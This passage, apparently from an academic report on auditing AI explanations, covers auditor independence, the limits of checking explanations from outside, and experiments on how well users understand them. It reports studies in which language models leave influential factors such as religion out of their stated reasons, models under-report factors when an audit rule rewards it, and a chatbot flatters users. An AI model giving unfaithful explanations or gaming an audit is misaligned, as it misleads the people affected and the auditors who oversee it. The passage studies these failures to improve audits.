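Davis and colleagues found that most of the audits in their scoping review had no independent auditor. Fewer than half of the 58 documents used the word "auditor" for anyone involved, and those that did often didn't indicate the person's position or skills. Nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. Developers of the audited system took part in 46.6% of the audits, usually because only they had access to the necessary data or models. In aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete specified training.

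This finding is narrow because the review covers only audits that examine more than the model itself, and most of the documents are proposals. The searches date from November 2024 and mostly cover academic databases, so they probably miss many commercial audits. The percentages reflect how researchers think about a new kind of audit and are not an estimate of the share of all AI audits that lack independence.

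In 39.7% of the documents in the review, end users took leading roles in the audit, mainly to report faults they had run into. This is more encouraging for comprehensibility, although users are not independent auditors in the usual sense, and reporting a fault is different from showing what they understood. A formal audit that excludes users to look more professional could lose the people best placed to notice that an explanation makes no sense.

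### What happens when the auditee pays

The main conflict of interest comes from future fees. Suppose the bank pays an audit firm €300,000 a year. Under a ban on result-dependent fees, the firm receives this amount whether its opinion is positive or negative, but the bank can hire a different firm the next year. If the contract could run for ten years, a negative opinion in the first year puts up to €2.7 million of later fees at risk. Companies also replace auditors for good reasons, so a change of auditor after a negative opinion does not by itself prove that the opinion was the cause.

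An auditor can favour a client without lying. Many steps in a transparency audit require judgement, including deciding how many notices to sample and whether to accept the auditee's definition of "clear". An auditor who resolves each doubt in the client's favour can produce a positive opinion in which every step looks defensible. This is easier when the criteria are vague, so audits of comprehensibility are more exposed to such bias than audits of whether a platform published a report on time, for example.

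Auditors face more pressure when they also sell consultancy to the company they audit. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved misleading accounts. When the DSA was still a draft, the Counter Extremism Project (2021) warned that auditors might give positive results to protect consultancy contracts, and called for auditing and consultancy to be separated. The 12-month rule in the final law partly does this.

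Reputation gives auditors a reason to be strict. A firm known for approving bad systems may lose clients who want a credible opinion, and it may face lawsuits. This works fairly well in accounting because false accounts tend to be discovered eventually, when a company runs out of money. A false reason in a loan refusal notice may never be discovered, because applicants have no way to compare their notices with the scoring model. An auditor who wrongly approves a bank's explanations is therefore less likely to be exposed than one who wrongly approves its accounts.

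### Why an auditee might still choose

Companies have some good arguments for choosing their own auditors. An auditor needs source code, internal data and time with engineers, and a company will probably share these more readily with a firm it trusts with confidential information. Audits of AI need scarce expertise, and the company knows better than a regulator which skills its system requires. Contracting directly is also quick, which matters if a developer wants an audit finished before a product launch.

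The access argument is the weakest of these where the law already grants auditors access. Article 37 of the DSA requires platforms to give auditors all relevant data and answer their questions, and a platform would have to cooperate in the same way with an auditor it hadn't chosen. The Illinois law gives auditors access to all reasonably necessary materials, although the developer may forbid them to copy documents or take them off the premises. The argument is much stronger for voluntary audits, because a company that dislikes its assigned auditor can decline the audit.

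Expertise is a better reason to let companies choose their auditors, at least for now. A regulator that picked auditors at random from a long list could assign an accounting firm to a recommender system with hundreds of components. To avoid this without giving the company a free choice, the regulator could approve several firms for each type of system and pick among them, or choose from three candidates the company nominates. Either method would take longer than a private contract, but for a yearly audit the regulator can choose months ahead.

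### Remedies for the conflict

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy for conflicts of interest and the one lawmakers use most. DSA audit reports contain a declaration of interests, and Illinois reports must describe conflicts and how the auditor manages them. These disclosures help readers spot unusual ties, such as a shared investor. They are less useful for the tie nearly every auditor has, payment by the auditee, because readers cannot tell how far to discount the opinion for it.

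Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest from consultancy work, but not the auditor's incentive to please the auditee in order to be rehired. The DSA's ten-year limit does little to reduce that incentive, because the auditor still has future fees to protect for most of the decade. A single term of perhaps four years, which the auditee could neither cut short nor renew, would remove most of the incentive. The drawback is that each new auditor would have to learn a complicated system from scratch, and might miss things in the first year that its predecessor would have caught.

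Under pooled payment, companies pay into a common fund that pays auditors at a set rate, so auditors aren't paid directly by the companies they audit. This only works if someone other than the auditee chooses the auditor. Otherwise, auditors will still compete to please the companies that hire them. The industry as a whole could also put pressure on whoever runs the fund. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises this concern about proposals for an AI body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US securities brokers regulate themselves. Industry funding would immediately raise questions about the body's incentives.

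When a regulator assigns the auditor, the auditee has no choice. The AI Act does something similar for police and immigration biometrics, and in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors were randomly assigned and paid centrally. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists other options in current US proposals, including competing private verification organisations, a single testing body, a government approval agency and outside assessors who work inside AI companies. It warns that a badly designed system could protect companies more than people.

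The last remedy is to inspect the auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from a US advocacy group, compares future AI auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison is apt, but since the Enron scandal the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has inspected the US accounting firms that audit listed companies. For 2023, the board reported that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in about 46% of the audits its staff reviewed. The overall rate is probably lower, since the staff choose many audits because they look risky. Even so, these were experienced firms working to detailed standards, and without inspections few outsiders would have known about the missing evidence.

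Inspection would suit comprehensibility particularly well, because an inspector can repeat a comprehension test. If the bank's auditor reported that 75% of readers understood the notice, but only 50% of a fresh sample of 200 applicants did, the inspector would have good reason to check how the auditor recruited its readers and worded its questions. Inspectors would not need access to the scoring model. Of the remedies here, assignment and inspection seem the most promising, because they change what an auditor gains from leniency. They are also the most expensive and require a regulator with enough staff to run them.

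### Grading independence

Most rules treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading it from 0 to 3 on each of three dimensions. They designed the scheme for audits of AI agents (systems that plan and use tools with little supervision) and for audits in which the auditor uses AI.

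The first dimension is who controls the auditor:

- **Grade 0:** the people who run the system review it themselves.
- **Grade 1:** another team in the same organisation does the review.
- **Grade 2:** the auditee engages and pays a separate organisation.
- **Grade 3:** a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access.

On this scale a typical DSA audit would get a 2. The second dimension is how much technology the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system, and the third is how hard it would be to tamper with the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a regulator-appointed auditor that used the auditee's AI model to read the auditee's unverified account of its behaviour would get 0.

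The second dimension matters because similar systems make similar mistakes. If a system and an AI auditor each miss 10% of faults independently, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss a fault is 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.44, so both would miss the same fault about 5% of the time. Those judges were scoring text, so the figure is only a rough guide for audits.

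This matters for comprehensibility because an auditor may be tempted to replace human readers with a language model. If the bank used one model to write its refusal notices and the auditor used a model from the same family to judge their clarity, the result would be weak evidence. Models tend to rate text like their own more highly, and their ratings may not reflect whether loan applicants understand the notices.

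Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposal does not establish how much it matters who pays the auditor. In their calculations, an external auditor with separate technology and well-protected evidence finds and reports 83.7% of the faults that the auditee missed, averaged over four kinds of fault. If a regulator appoints the auditor and nothing else changes, the figure rises to 93.0%. This difference comes entirely from assuming that auditors paid by the auditee report 90% of what they find, while auditors appointed by a third party report everything. Ghanem and Al-Bander say they chose such values rather than measuring them.

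A drawback of the weakest-link rule is that it hides improvements. An auditor who moves from grade 1 to grade 3 on evidence gets no credit while another dimension stays at 1. Publishing all three grades, as the proposal requires, largely solves this. A reader could then see that the bank's auditor was a separate firm that relied entirely on records the bank could have edited, which is more useful than seeing the word "independent" on the cover.

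None of the three dimensions covers the auditor's competence or the choice of questions. The paper acknowledges that a high grade on a badly designed audit yields only "well-attested irrelevance". An auditor could score 3 on all three dimensions and spend a month examining the bank's notices without ever showing one to an applicant.

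## Whether an outside auditor can verify that an explanation is true

If a bank says it refused a loan because of the applicant's high debt payments, even an auditor with no ties to the bank has to find out whether that was the real reason. Computer scientists have studied how well an outsider can check this using only a system's decisions and the explanations that come with them. For complicated systems, an outsider can verify little without choosing the test cases or looking inside the system.

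### What one explanation can show

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an AI system that customers can reach only over a network to a club bouncer who turns a man away because of his skin colour but tells him it was because of his white shoes. The man can check that his shoes are white, but not whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes.

The loan applicant also cannot show from a single explanation that the stated reason is false, because one decision is compatible with many rules. She knows that she pays €1,100 a month towards debts and that the bank refused her. Both facts are consistent with the reason in the notice, but they would also be true if the bank had refused her because of her postcode.

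An auditor can, however, catch an incomplete explanation by comparing two decisions. If two applicants match on every factor the bank admits to using, but the bank approves only one, something else made the difference. Le Merrer and Trédan measured how hard such pairs are to find, using a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers described by 24 features. They trained 30 small neural networks to sort the customers into good and bad credit risks, then replaced four sensitive features with the values of other customers. Replacing all four changed the result in 4.25% of cases on average. Replacing only sex and personal status changed it in 0.27%. They calculate that a user would need 160 pairs to be 99% confident of catching a model that relied on all four features, and 2,555 pairs for sex and personal status alone.

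Finding a contradictory pair can take far more applications than one customer could submit, though an auditor could submit enough of them automatically. The bigger difficulty is that failing to find a pair only makes heavy use of an undisclosed factor less likely and doesn't rule it out, whereas finding one proves the bank used such a factor. The published version, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), also acknowledges that permitted factors can stand in for forbidden ones. For example, a bank that openly uses postcodes might disadvantage an ethnic group without producing a contradictory pair.

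### Explanations that users could refute themselves

TikTok's explanations sometimes described the user incorrectly, although Le Merrer and Trédan assume that an explanation at least gets this right. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, ran automated accounts on the platform and compared the reasons TikTok gave for recommending videos with what the accounts had done. TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it recommended to one account that had never posted a comment.

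This behavioural test worked because the researchers controlled the accounts and so had a complete record of their behaviour. A real user who never comments could have refuted the explanation without help, though most people would probably assume they had forgotten a comment. The researchers can't tell from the mismatch whether TikTok made a technical error or used a very loose definition of "commented", and the company may have changed its explanations since. Even a correct statement about the user wouldn't verify the explanation, because someone who has commented on similar videos may be seeing this one for another reason. TikTok also always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, which a user can hardly dispute or learn from.

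Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, cite this finding to warn platform auditors. An auditor who accepts a platform's explanations as evidence of how the platform works reasons in a circle.

### Pooling many explanations

A group of people may be able to verify explanations that one person could not verify alone. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor, or a group of customers organised by a charity, who pools the decisions and explanations from a random sample of cases. The auditor cannot choose the cases or see the model.

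They treat an explanation as having two parts, a region of similar cases and a simple rule that should predict the system's decisions within that region. For the loan applicant, the region might be everyone who earns between €2,200 and €2,600 a month and pays more than €700 towards debts, and the rule might be that the bank refuses all of them. The auditor then checks whether the explanations are consistent with the decisions:

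1. For each explanation, find the other sampled applicants who fall in its region.
2. Count how often the bank's actual decision differs from the rule. If 40 applicants fall in the region and the bank approved 6 of them, the estimated error is 15%.
3. Compare this error with a tolerance fixed in advance, called γ. With γ at 10%, this explanation fails.
4. Estimate the share of all explanations that fail.

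The procedure depends on finding other applicants in the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the probability that a random case falls in an explanation's region its local mass, and the smallest local mass across all cases the locality, λ. They prove a lower bound on the number of cases an auditor needs, which is roughly

c / (ε × λ^(1 − kε))

where c and k are constants and ε is the larger of two permitted errors, one in applying the tolerance (ε₁) and one in the final share (ε₂). With fewer cases than this, whatever method the auditor uses, there is some system and some set of explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a method that succeeds with about 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the permitted errors are small, both bounds grow in proportion to 1/λ, so a cleverer analysis of the same data can't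 get around a small region.

The region where an explanation holds shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose the bank's model uses 20 independent features and an explanation holds for half the range of each, with applicants spread evenly. A random applicant falls in the region with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. If the bank decides 100,000 applications a year, there is about a 9% chance that any of them falls in the region. The auditor would need about 42 million decisions to find 40 comparable applicants.

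An explanation that restricts only two features, again to half the range of each, covers a quarter of all applicants, so about 40 of 160 decisions would fall in its region. But a two-feature rule will often predict a 20-feature model badly. Explanations of complicated models therefore tend to be either inaccurate or nearly impossible to check this way. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an artificial example in which the data lie on three nested spheres. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, that share is less than one in a billion.

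These worst-case results guarantee that hard cases exist for every auditor, but other cases may be easy. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that anchors, which are explanations in the form of simple if-then rules, can be audited on tables with few columns, and a small loan model might qualify. Their framework also doesn't cover SHAP, a popular method that divides responsibility for an output among the features without specifying any region. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) adds theoretical support for the negative result for anchors. Explanations can also score well on the test by matching the decisions closely and still mislead people in some other way.

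The proof depends largely on the requirement that cases be random. An auditor who can submit invented applications can place them all inside the region. By a standard statistical bound, 185 such applications are enough to estimate the rule's accuracy to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, whether the model has 2 features or 20. Choosing the test cases can therefore be more useful to an auditor than having millions of pooled decisions, provided that the auditor knows what realistic applicants in that region look like and the bank answers with the model it actually uses.

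### When explanations make an audit cheaper

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) reports much more encouraging results, but for a different task. Its auditor uses explanations to find out faster whether a particular feature, such as postcode, ever changes a decision. Without explanations, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If postcode changes the decision in 1% of pairs, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one such pair.

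The number of queries falls most for linear models, which add up the features with fixed weights and refuse applications that score below a cut-off. The auditor asks for a counterfactual explanation, which is the closest version of an application that would have received the opposite decision. The smallest change that brings a refused application up to the cut-off alters each feature in proportion to its weight. So if the closest approved version of the woman's application has the same postcode, the weight on postcode must be zero. The auditor therefore needs only one query instead of the 300 pairs.

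Decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions, take more queries. On a dataset of credit card defaults, Yadav and colleagues needed an average of 17 queries for a tree with 234 nodes, compared with 176 for random testing. For a tree with 1,030 nodes, they needed 54, compared with 905. Anchors don't help in the worst case, but in an experiment on income data, typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half.

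In XAudit, Yadav and colleagues assume that the auditor knows what type of model the company uses and that the company answers truthfully. Because of the second assumption, their auditor can take the accuracy of the explanations for granted and use them as evidence about something else, while Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor is trying to find out whether the explanations are accurate.

When Yadav and colleagues drop this assumption, most of the advantage disappears. If the company answers every query from a different model, the auditor cannot detect it. If the decisions are real but the explanations may be false, checking an anchor's stated accuracy to within a margin Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² queries. Testing directly for a feature that matters in a share Δ of pairs takes on the order of 1/Δ. When Δ is 1%, that is 10,000 queries compared with 100, ignoring constants. They conclude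 that an auditor who thinks the company is likely to lie should ignore anchors and test the decisions.

Counterfactuals are easier to check, at least in part. If the bank tells the woman that debt payments below €700 would have got her the loan, the auditor can test this with one query by submitting her application with payments of €690. Verifying that no smaller change would have been enough is much harder, and for some types of model it is computationally intractable. But the woman mainly needs to know whether reducing her payments to that level would work. An auditor can test that if the bank has to state a specific figure, but not if it only says "your debts are too high".

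### Accurate explanations that reveal little

An explanation can be accurate and still tell its reader almost nothing about other cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts with all the models of a given type that would have made the same decision about an applicant, then discards those that would have produced a different explanation. The paper calls the explanation informative if the remaining models vary less in how they decide other cases than the original set did.

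By this definition, SHAP and anchors are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size, and counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions with no limit on how sharply they can change. The bank's statement about a payment of €690 could be true while the same model refuses her at €680. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the result holds for any finite number of them. Explanations become informative once the model is known to be simple enough, for example because its trees are shallow or its scores cannot jump when an application changes slightly.

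This gives the auditor a reason to look at the model before its explanations. Galdon Clavell's checklist includes the question of whether a model is suitably simple, and the answer determines whether anybody can safely generalise from the notices. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how stable the model or the explanation is. If, for instance, the bank showed that its score changes by at most one point for every €50 of debt payments, an applicant five points above the cut-off could work out that an extra €100 a month would not get her refused.

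### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write out reasons for their own decisions, often as a chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model produces before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that such text can be persuasive without reflecting how the model actually decided. It proposes that the stated steps should affect the conclusion and include every critical cause, but an auditor cannot establish either point by reading the text.

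Models' explanations often omit things that influenced their answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to reason at length acknowledge relying on a hint in less than 20% of cases. The researchers in those experiments knew what to look for because they had supplied the hint themselves, but an auditor usually lacks that knowledge.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) developed a way to search, without inside access, for factors that a model's explanations omit. One language model reads a few sample cases and proposes factors that might matter. The method then creates two versions of many applications, with and without each factor, and counts how often the decision changes. It reports a factor if the effect is statistically significant and the tested model cites the factor in no more than 30% of the responses where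 the decision changed.

One study tested seven models, using 2,500 synthetic applications for a loan task. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, a single sentence about religion changed a refusal to an approval, but the model cited the same debt-to-income ratio in both responses, treating it as disqualifying in the refusal and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Anyone who read only the refusal would have seen a sensible financial reason.

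The evidence for that effect is strong, but for about a third of the biases found across all the tasks, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The method also finds only factors that a language model has already proposed. Detecting small effects takes many tests. With a sample of 60 applications, an auditor would expect a difference of only about two approvals, which could easily be due to chance.

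Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. Five other language models made the predictions, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

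If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is the gain divided by the largest possible gain, 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease and income, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

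However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men. Its explanation was that it would not intervene when both groups were the same size. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it chose to swerve.

The two studies are compatible, because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit a factor that changes a few decisions in a hundred. These explanations may be good enough for an applicant who wants a rough idea of what matters, but they can't rule out discrimination, because they can omit a factor with an effect of 3.7 percentage points, or 370 approvals in every 10,000 applications.

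Randomness complicates all such tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. If a model approves a certain application nine times out of ten, two identical copies of that application will get different decisions 18% of the time. One changed decision is therefore weak evidence that the factor the auditor altered made the difference. The auditor has to run each version repeatedly and compare the approval rates.

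Auditors also have to decide which factors to test, and *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that concentrating on the factors an explanation names rewards a model for leaving factors out. In the paper's setting, a model reports how much each factor influenced its answer, and an auditor with a limited budget changes some of the factors and penalises the squared difference between the report and the test result. If a factor changes the answer half the time and the auditor tests it three times, even a truthful report receives an average penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.08, because three tests give a noisy estimate. If the auditor tests factors in proportion to their reported importance, a model can avoid this penalty by reporting that no factor mattered.

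Zhang and colleagues propose reserving part of the budget for tests that don't depend on the report. When they explicitly told five commercial language models the payoffs, the models switched almost completely between under-reporting and honesty as the audit rule changed. A company deciding what to put in its notices probably faces a similar incentive. An auditor of the bank should therefore use some tests to check postcode, age and religion, even though the notice mentions only debt.

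### What deeper access adds

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model when the system is complicated, but they leave open which kinds of access would be enough. The table shows what each kind of access would add in the loan case.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Real decisions and their explanations | Find contradictions and false statements about applicants | Most explanations of complicated models |
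| Test queries of the auditor's choice | Change one factor at a time | Whether the tested model is the one that decides real cases |
| Code and model weights | Run unlimited tests on a fixed copy, see how complex the model is and how the notices are generated | Which version decided a particular case |
| Logs | Match each notice to the inputs, score and model version behind it | Whether the logs are complete |
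| Staff | Learn about manual overrides and undocumented changes | Whether their accounts are accurate |

Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. In a linear model, the auditor can read from them how much debt payments count. In a language model with billions of weights, no single weight shows this. Access to the weights is mainly useful there because the auditor can run as many controlled tests as necessary without depending on the company's answers. Training data can also help, for example by showing whether the model learned from discriminatory past decisions.

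An auditor can use decision logs to test the explanations that applicants actually received. Suppose the auditor takes 1,000 logged refusals whose notices give debt payments as the reason, loads the model version that made each decision, and reruns the applications with payments lowered to the figure in the notice. If the model now approves 930, the notices were right about what would have changed the result in 93% of cases, with a margin of error of less than two percentage points. Neither outside queries nor a code review alone can test these notices.

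Staff can tell an auditor things that neither the model nor any file records, such as a loan officer's habit of refusing borderline applicants whatever the score. But employees may believe an outdated description of the system, so interviews are best for deciding what to test. Solarova and colleagues list the procedures available under the accountants' assurance standard. These range from asking staff and reading samples of code to re-performance, where the auditor independently carries out a procedure to see whether it works as documented.

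Access to the model also doesn't make its explanations reliable. Günther and colleagues cite several studies showing that a dishonest provider can manipulate common explanation tools, so an auditor who runs such a tool on the bank's model may still get a misleading answer. The auditor therefore needs to check the tool's output by testing the model's decisions directly.

Companies often resist full access because their models are valuable trade secrets. Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the model to a trusted third party who would answer the auditor's queries. *ExpProof* (2025) instead uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The bank could prove that it computed an explanation correctly from one fixed model while keeping the model confidential. That would rule out using one model for decisions and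 another for explanations. The proof would not help if the bank had built the model itself to produce harmless-looking explanations, and *ExpProof* acknowledges that the explanations would also have to be faithful and stable.

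## Experiments on what users understand and how audit labels affect their trust

Even if the bank's auditor establishes that the refusal notices give the true reason, the woman whose loan the bank refused may misread hers. From roughly the weakest evidence of understanding to the strongest, the auditor could:

1. run a readability formula on the notice
2. ask applicants whether they found it clear
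3. quiz them on what it says
4. ask them to predict how the bank would decide a changed application
5. show them a decision that is wrong and see whether they notice

### Readability formulas

The best-known formula, Flesch Reading Ease, needs no readers at all:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text, and most prose scores between 0 and 100. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 206.835 − 20.3 − 126.9, or about 60, which people usually consider plain English. A text with 40 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores 206.835 − 40.6 − 152.28, or about 14, which is typical of a dense contract. Sentence length accounts for about 20 of the 46 points between them, so a company could gain those points by splitting every sentence in two and keeping all the difficult words.

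Because the formula uses only two averages, shuffling the words within each sentence or replacing a true reason with a false one of the same length doesn't change the score. For example, a bank might tell an applicant, "Your score was low. The cut was not met. The file is shut." This notice scores about 118, far above most children's books, but it doesn't explain why the bank refused her.

*Terms and Conditions of Online Platforms* cites Daniel Schwarcz and Janice Redish as critics of readability formulas. Redish points out that the formulas ignore how a text is organised, and that jargon can consist of short words. "Charge" has one syllable, but in a loan document it can mean a fee or a lender's claim on someone's house. Simplifying a text to improve its score can also remove legal distinctions that the reader needs.

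A low score is still a useful warning. An auditor with 50 notice templates could start with the ones that score 14, but would have to test the ones that score 60 on readers to find out whether they work.

### Asking people whether they understood

People can feel that they understand a system better without learning how it works. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to let an adviser invest some of it. One group got a human adviser, and three got an AI adviser called FinBot. Of those three, one read nothing about FinBot's quality, one read that an outside body had certified it, and one read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it worked correctly.

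All the participants then rated statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works" on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.95 for FinBot without assurance, 3.16 with the certificate and 3.30 with the proof. These differences were small. The type of assurance explained about 4% of the variation in ratings, and only the gap between no assurance and the proof was clearly larger than chance. But the certificate and the proof described how someone had checked FinBot, not how FinBot picks investments. An auditor who relied on such ratings might conclude that the assurance had made the system easier to understand.

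User satisfaction is no better as a measure. *Usable Is Not Enough (2026)* tested an AI assistant for reviewing scientific literature on 63 people, who generally found it usable. Although the assistant had compulsory checkpoints for human review, 22 participants rated their trust in its summaries without further checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. The sample was small, and the ratings don't show how much trust the summaries deserved. The paper also cites Buçinca and colleagues, who found that making people think before they accept an AI's answer reduces over-reliance, but that people like such designs less. The interface with the best ratings could therefore be the one whose users check its answers least.

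### Quizzes on the content

A quiz tests whether readers took in what a text says, and some other fields already require similar checks. According to the thesis *Terms and Conditions of Online Platforms*, EU investment law requires firms to assess, often with a questionnaire, whether ordinary clients know enough to understand the risks of a complex product. The Declaration of Helsinki, a set of ethical principles for medical research, requires researchers to ensure that volunteers understand the information before they consent. The thesis also reports an experiment on online consent forms in which a quiz and a fixed reading time made people more likely to follow the form's instructions, while the form's length had no effect.

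The thesis proposes amending Article 14 of the DSA to require users to take a quiz of five to ten multiple-choice questions. Users would see the correct answer after each question and could continue even if they got it wrong. Platforms would keep anonymised records of completion. The quiz might help users learn, though the thesis concedes that it could also add to their fatigue with consent forms. The completion records would be almost useless to an auditor, because a platform could comply even if every user got every question wrong. Auditors would have much better evidence if platforms also had to keep each user's first answers.

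The loan applicant could also pass a quiz by copying a phrase from the notice without knowing whether debt payments of €900 a month would be low enough.

### Predicting the system and catching its errors

A prediction test goes further, because readers must apply what they learned to a new case. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes the four classic experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. The model used either two features of an apartment or eight. Some participants could see how much each feature added to the predicted price, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

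In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict for a new apartment, as a measure of how well they understood it. Those who saw the inner workings of the two-feature model guessed best. The test statistics imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations, so a typical person in this group did better than roughly four in five people in the others.

But these participants were no better at using the model. It was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments, so they would have done better by following it closely. Although they reported slightly more confidence in the model, they strayed from its predictions about as much as people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model.

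In an experiment on predicting apartment prices, people who could see the model's workings corrected a large mistake less than people who couldn't. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction for the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, was far too high. The difference between the groups was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower apartment prices. Information overload seems to be the main reason. In a later experiment, the difference practically disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. People also caught more errors when they had made their own estimate before seeing the model.

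The participants were online workers with no money of their own at stake, and a linear model is far simpler than most current AI systems. Auditors still have good reason to test prediction and error detection separately, because the same presentation improved one and worsened the other. An applicant mainly needs to predict what would get her the loan. A loan officer who can overrule the system has to recognise when it is wrong, and a lot of accurate detail on the screen could make that harder.

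### What warnings and disclosures change

More recent experiments have tested the notices that companies and regulators favour, such as warnings about a system's limits. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2025 experiment in which 418 people in the UK saw the output of an AI that looks for skin cancer. Each person judged 15 cases, with a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the result. Before they started, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer. Four other groups got less information.

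Ventura and colleagues then compared people's ratings with how well the AI had performed on those cases. Of the different introductions, only the warning about limits reliably affected how closely the ratings matched performance, and only for ratings of individual cases. The match didn't steadily improve as people worked through the 15 cases. Which set of 15 cases people saw mattered considerably more than which introduction they read. This is a problem for auditors because a company that can choose the test cases could influence the result more than it could by rewriting the notice.

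The participants also had trouble distinguishing between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. When people answer a survey question about trust, they may be reporting a general impression of the system.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested notices on a chatbot. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that always treated the user's behaviour as justified. Some people saw no banner above the chat, and others saw one of three:

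- a statement that the chatbot was AI and not human
- a warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong
- the same warning, plus a statement that such agreement harms relationships and well-being

The plain AI statement, which is close to what Article 50 of the AI Act requires, had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Most people in the other groups had probably realised they were talking to an AI anyway. The two warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, depending on the type of trust. Lower trust was appropriate because the chatbot was flattering its users. But people who saw the warnings were still about as convinced that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

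The warnings may still have had a small benefit. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect they cared about. The 95% confidence intervals for the two warnings include reductions of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were in the right. But the warnings clearly changed what people thought of the chatbot more than they changed its influence on them. If an auditor had asked users only whether they trusted the chatbot less, the warnings would have looked effective.

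Honest disclosure can also lose an organisation trust that it may deserve. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes real news stories that told readers how journalists had used AI. A journalist had reviewed all the AI-assisted content, and most of the disclosures mentioned this, yet 42% of respondents said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story. People are not very good at reporting changes in their own trust, so a comparison with readers who saw no disclosure would be stronger evidence. Even so, a newsroom that saw this figure would be tempted to disclose less.

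*Bridging the Communication Gap (2025)*, an interview study of labels that summarise a model's properties, found that people's needs depend on how much they know about AI, and that technical measurements may overwhelm ordinary users. The interviewees disagreed about whether companies should issue such labels themselves. One wanted a central body, so that not everyone could make up their own.

### Whether audit seals raise trust

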